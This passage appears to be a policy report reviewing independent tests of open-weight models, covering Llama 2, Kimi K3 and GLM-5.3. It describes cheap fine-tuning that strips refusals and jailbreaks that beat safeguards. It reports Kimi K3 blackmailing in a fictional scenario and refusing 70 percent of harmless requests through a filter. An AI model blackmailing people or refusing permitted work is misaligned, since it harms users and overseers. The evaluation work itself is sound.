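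10a Labs concludes that removing a stripped model does little once others have copied it. The stripped models in its study had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, spread over different accounts. But three accounts had produced 52 percent of the copies, and one of them, responsible for 11 percent, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A host that acted against a few large accounts would make stripped models harder to find, although it wouldn't reach copies on other sites or private machines.

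A host would also have to decide which models to remove. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended models without refusals. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Removing every such model would affect both groups.

A derivative is hard to identify if its publisher doesn't want to disclose its origin. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, but compression, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with other models' weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole site this way would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods don't handle merged models.

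Retesting has the same problem of scale. At about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, a team that tested ten a week would cover less than 1 percent of them. Most don't need testing, however, so the team could concentrate on those that many people download, that score well above the original on general ability, or that were trained on biology or security data. The developer could also retest the original whenever much better tools appear, since an attacker could use those tools with any copy.

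The rerun of Meta's hacking tests showed that a retest can overturn a published conclusion within months. A developer can't recall released weights, but a bad result could still warn software defenders and companies that sell DNA, and it would give the developer reason to be more careful with its next release. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI puts less emphasis on the period after release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models, because it recognizes that open-weight models are hard to monitor once released.

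### What outsiders can fix, and what attackers still lack

Supporters of open release point out that the freedom to change a model also lets outsiders find and repair its faults. DeepSeek's release of R1, for example, let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. A derivative can also be a safety tool itself, as gpt-oss-safeguard is meant to be. Casper and colleagues list many unsolved problems but still expect that a good future for AI will include both open and closed models.

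Outside repair works best for faults that hurt the user. Businesses have good reason to install a corrected version of a model that writes insecure code. But if the fault is that the model helps with attacks, the person most likely to exploit it will want to keep the old version. Outsiders can make later models safer and help defenders understand the threat, but they can't fix a copy that an attacker has already saved.

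Removing a model's refusals doesn't give an attacker the materials, equipment or laboratory skill needed for a biological attack. Most of the novices in Hong's trial failed even with the safety classifiers switched off. If these practical barriers stay high, thousands of derivatives without refusals may add little biological risk. The argument is weaker for people who already have laboratory training, and it hardly applies to hacking, which an attacker can do from a computer.

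A developer that relies on these barriers is also predicting conditions it doesn't control, for as long as copies of its model remain in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable. It calls for worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning and for work to make society more resilient to the risks. The stricter screening of DNA orders that the Redwood analyst favors is one way to build that resilience.

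## What independent tests found, and how good they are

Whether a test reports danger or safety, it needs enough participants, a fair baseline and strong elicitation. Outsiders' tests vary widely in how well they meet these standards, and some have the same flaws that critics find in developers' work.

### A hackathon with Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at SecureBio, describe a hackathon at MIT in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. The researchers wanted to know what would happen if a developer trained a very capable model to refuse every dangerous request and then published its weights.

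The researchers used two versions of Llama 2 70B, then the largest open-weight model. "Base" was Meta's chat version, which kept its refusals. "Spicy" was a copy that someone else had fine-tuned to remove the refusals, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers. Participants questioned both versions for one to three hours and could search the web for papers the models suggested. They were told to state their pretended malicious purpose openly. Base had imperfect safeguards, but it would reliably refuse a self-declared terrorist, so it could stand in for a future model that refuses every dangerous request.

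Base almost always refused to help, while Spicy almost always tried. All but one participant found Spicy much more useful. No participant gathered everything needed for a complete route to the virus, though one came very close. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate among similar people is zero to about 20 percent, based on no successes among 17 participants.

The Spicy version cost $200 to make, while the researchers estimated that renting enough computing power to train Llama 2 from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study, and it supports the objection that a developer who tests only a model with refusals hasn't tested what attackers will have. Base could supply the same information once somebody got past its refusals, so removing them did not give the model new abilities.

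The evidence about how much the model helped is weaker. When participants missed a key piece of information, the researchers asked Spicy the right question themselves, and it answered correctly every time. They also found that Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. Novices usually can't do that, and the participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and citations. The researchers' own run therefore mainly shows what the model could do for someone who already knew the answers.

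### The missing internet group

Nobody in the hackathon worked with the internet alone, so the study can't show what Llama 2 added beyond a search engine. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made this the main objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), arguing that evidence for restricting open models has to show both that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that the lack of this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon.

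The researchers at the hackathon didn't measure how much of the key information non-experts could find without a model. Experts could find all of it, because the researchers had compiled their checklist from published sources. Nobody tried the steps in a laboratory, where a would-be attacker might fail for reasons unrelated to information.

Gopal and colleagues argue in their paper that a model makes scattered material quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. They say they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. 1a3orn replied that their argument is mostly a prediction about future models, and that an experiment with Llama 2 does little to support it. Someone could have made the same argument against search engines when they were new.

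One of the researchers said in an online discussion that the team had considered including a control group that used Google, which would have made the study substantially more rigorous, but decided against it. The researcher agreed that without one, the study does not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still expected later models to do so.

Critics say developers would have released their models whatever the tests showed. Part of this study has a similar problem, because if the participants had learned nothing, the researchers could still have predicted that better models would teach them more. The part about refusals was a fairer test, since fine-tuning could have failed to remove them or could have ruined the model.

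1a3orn also objected to a change in the paper. Critics had complained that the researchers trained Spicy on virology papers and then blamed the model for containing the information in them. In a revision posted on November 1, 2023, the researchers said this training had not appreciably improved the model, but they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without it. This would answer the complaint if true, but readers have to take it on trust, as they do OpenAI's claim to have thresholds it won't publish.

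The researchers also withheld the full chat logs and the details of each route. They had a better reason for secrecy than most developers do, since the logs could help someone obtain a virus. They offered additional logs to people with a legitimate interest.

Reflection's trial of Beam used the same virus, and nine of ten Beam users scored zero after five hours. That result looks very different from Gopal's but is compatible with it, because the trials differed in scoring, participants and tools. Gopal's team gave credit for individual pieces of information in the chat logs, while Reflection's expert marked a finished laboratory plan. Gopal's participants, some of them graduate students in synthetic biology, had web access and a model that rarely refused. Reflection's participants had no scientific training, no web access and a model that may have refused often.

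Later work partly supports the prediction about better models. In Zhang's study, novices using models from 2025 were far more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices using the internet alone. The 153-person laboratory trial was too small to show whether models help as much with physical work.

Gopal and colleagues recommended that developers who publish weights be legally liable for catastrophes above a set size and carry insurance against them. They accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good. Their case for liability therefore depends much more on their forecast than on what the 17 participants did.

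### Kimi K2.5, a release without a safety evaluation

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Outside researchers published one in April, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model's dual-use abilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, were similar to those of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.5 refused less often than those models, and low-cost fine-tuning removed most of its remaining refusals.

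Moonshot had said nothing about catastrophic risk, so this evaluation doesn't contradict any claim. It does give some evidence to people deciding whether to use or regulate the model. Because it includes fine-tuning, it is also more relevant to an open-weight release than a test of the original model alone.

A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift, because the model answers prepared questions by itself. A real user has to think of the question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the instructions. Two models with equal scores may also help a person to very different degrees if one explains its answers more clearly.

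Matching GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't tell a reader how much Kimi K2.5 added to the open-weight models already in circulation, either.

### Two governments test Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. The agencies published their results on July 23 and updated them in August.

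The preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. A model is told about a flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning it into an attack. The last stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which can give the attacker control of the target.

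The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The ExploitBench average for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
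|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's ten attempts averaged 17 steps but were uneven. One reached the end of the network, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 percent, the same range as for the Beam users in Reflection's trial. The difference between one success and seven is still unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 2 percent of the time under Fisher's exact test, and one at least as large as that between one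 success and six would appear about 6 percent of the time.

The agencies' main finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best hacking models. But the American models were closed, and the agencies tested them with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. The comparison with GLM-5.2 better shows what releasing the weights would add, because GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, so its release probably improved the best hacking tool that attackers could freely download. These results would count against Moonshot if it had claimed, as Meta did for Code World Model, that its release was no more dangerous than existing open models.

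The tests may also underestimate what an attacker could do with Kimi K3. The agencies tested the model before its weights were public, so they could not have retrained it from those weights. They also ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Refusals were less of a problem, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI intended to test the model more fully once the weights were out.

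The Last Ones is easier than a real network. It has a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no active defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The agencies therefore limit their conclusion to attacks on small, weakly defended systems where someone directs the model and gives it initial access. This is more specific than "meaningful uplift" or "material expansion of the threat landscape" because it describes the kind of target and the help the model would need.

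Earlier government tests help show the pace of change. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found only a modest improvement over the older DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. AISI later ran 70 narrow hacking tests on newer open models. Import AI reports that GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by just under seven months.

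In AISI's tests during 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. But AISI cautioned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### An audit by one researcher

Government agencies can persuade companies to switch off safeguards for a test, while independent researchers usually have to test the service as offered. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and the company's content filter on. Agarwal also ran the published weights on another company's servers, without reasoning or that filter.

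Through Moonshot's service, the model appeared to refuse 70 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the filter returned empty answers. With the published weights, it refused 4 percent. In a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone, it did so in 4 percent of runs through the service and in 22 to 26 percent with the weights, depending on how Agarwal scored the answers.

Agarwal attributes some differences to the filter and others to the lack of reasoning, but both changed at once, so the design can't separate their effects. Running the published weights with reasoning on would have helped to separate them. The audit still gives a good reason not to apply safety results from a developer's hosted service to the weights that people download.

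The audit's biology results are less informative about danger. Kimi K3 answered 88.9 percent of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP correctly, compared with 86.7 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 85.0 percent for OpenAI's much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o's high score leaves the test little room to measure how much more a newer model knows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26.4 percent, but that figure is a poor measure of its biology knowledge because a filter blocked 757 questions and the scoring counted them as wrong. It answered 65.1 percent of the others correctly.

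Agarwal asked each question once in an ordinary chat format, without tools or retraining, and acknowledges that this approach is conservative and that neither set-up shows the model's full capability. AI Lab Watch criticizes developers for similarly limited elicitation.

Some of the audit's reporting is also hard to check. Agarwal describes all the logs as public, but the public files don't include Kimi K3's answers to individual questions on the biology and cybersecurity tests. The refusal test figures in an appendix are difficult to reconcile with those in the main text. Agarwal had invited Moonshot to respond but had not received an answer when the audit came out.

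Outside testers can face obstacles that developers don't. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use after Agarwal sent WMDP questions and other biological material through its service for the audit. Agarwal says this did not affect the results. But a researcher who lost access halfway through could be left with an incomplete comparison, and others may avoid such tests.

### A competitor tests GLM-5.3

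By September 2026, CAISI considered another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the most capable at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

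On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A gap that small could easily be chance. On a harder private test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every task.

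Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, was no longer the best closed model by then. In July, UK AISI / CAISI had reported that the leading American models reached the last stage of ExploitBench on 20 of 41 flaws (49 percent). The two evaluations may have differed in set-up or in how successes were counted. If the results are roughly comparable, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview but remained far behind the leading models.

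Anthropic's researchers also had people work with the models. In one session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. As in the Llama 2 hackathon, nobody did the same task without the model. That matters less here because the model did most of the work. But one successful session doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether someone with less expertise could manage it.

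To test what an attacker with the weights could do, the researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals and found that it kept most of its normal abilities. Simple techniques also got past the unaltered model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

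Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust open ones. It chose its own model as the baseline and ran one of the benchmarks privately. Those are good reasons to want a second opinion. CAISI's separate assessment provides one on how GLM-5.3 ranks among open models, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's findings about the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

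Developers of open models also test their rivals' models, as Meta and Reflection both did with gpt-oss-120b. A developer arguing that its model adds nothing new has an incentive to make existing models look capable, while Anthropic has an incentive to make an open competitor look dangerous. Both incentives favor high scores for another developer's model. Meta nevertheless gave gpt-oss modest hacking scores, which fit OpenAI's claim that the model was below the High threshold.

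### How the tests compare

The hackathon is the only test below that measured what a group of people could learn from a model, but it lacked the comparison needed to measure uplift. The hacking tests come closer to measuring real harm, because a model can carry out much of an attack by itself and a computer can check whether the attack worked. In biology, outsiders have mainly tested what models know and whether they refuse harmful requests.

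Most of these tests supply missing information without contradicting developers' claims. Project Zero's rerun of Meta's hacking tests is the clearest exception. It challenged Meta's reasoning but did not show that Llama was dangerous.

| Test | Baseline | Sample and elicitation | Retrained? | Bearing on developers' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 hackathon, Gopal and colleagues | The same model with refusals; no internet-only group | 17 people, 1 to 3 hours, web search allowed | Yes, to remove refusals and add virology | Shows that refusals are cheap to remove; tests no specific claim |
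| Rerun of Meta's hacking tests, Glazunov and Brand | Meta's original scores | Four models, with tools and up to 20 attempts | No | Undermines Meta's inference from low scores |
| Kimi K2.5, Yong and colleagues | GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Tests of dual-use ability and refusals | Yes, to remove refusals | Fills a silence |
| Kimi K3 hacking, UK AISI / CAISI | GLM-5.2, and US models without safeguards | 41 software flaws; 10 network attacks of up to 100 million tokens each | No | Adds public evidence; contradicts no specific claim |
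| Kimi K3 audit, Agarwal | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1,273 biology questions and other tests, without tools | No | Adds public evidence; contradicts no specific claim |
| Terrorism pilot, Tech Against Terrorism | The organization's judgment of what a web search would find | 27 models, almost 2,500 prompts, one answer each | Two models already had their refusals removed | Measures compliance; contradicts no specific claim |
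| GLM-5.3 hacking, Fasano and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview and older models | 410 attempts on ExploitBench, 100 private tasks and sessions with researchers | Yes, to weaken refusals | Challenges the strength of Z.ai's safeguards |
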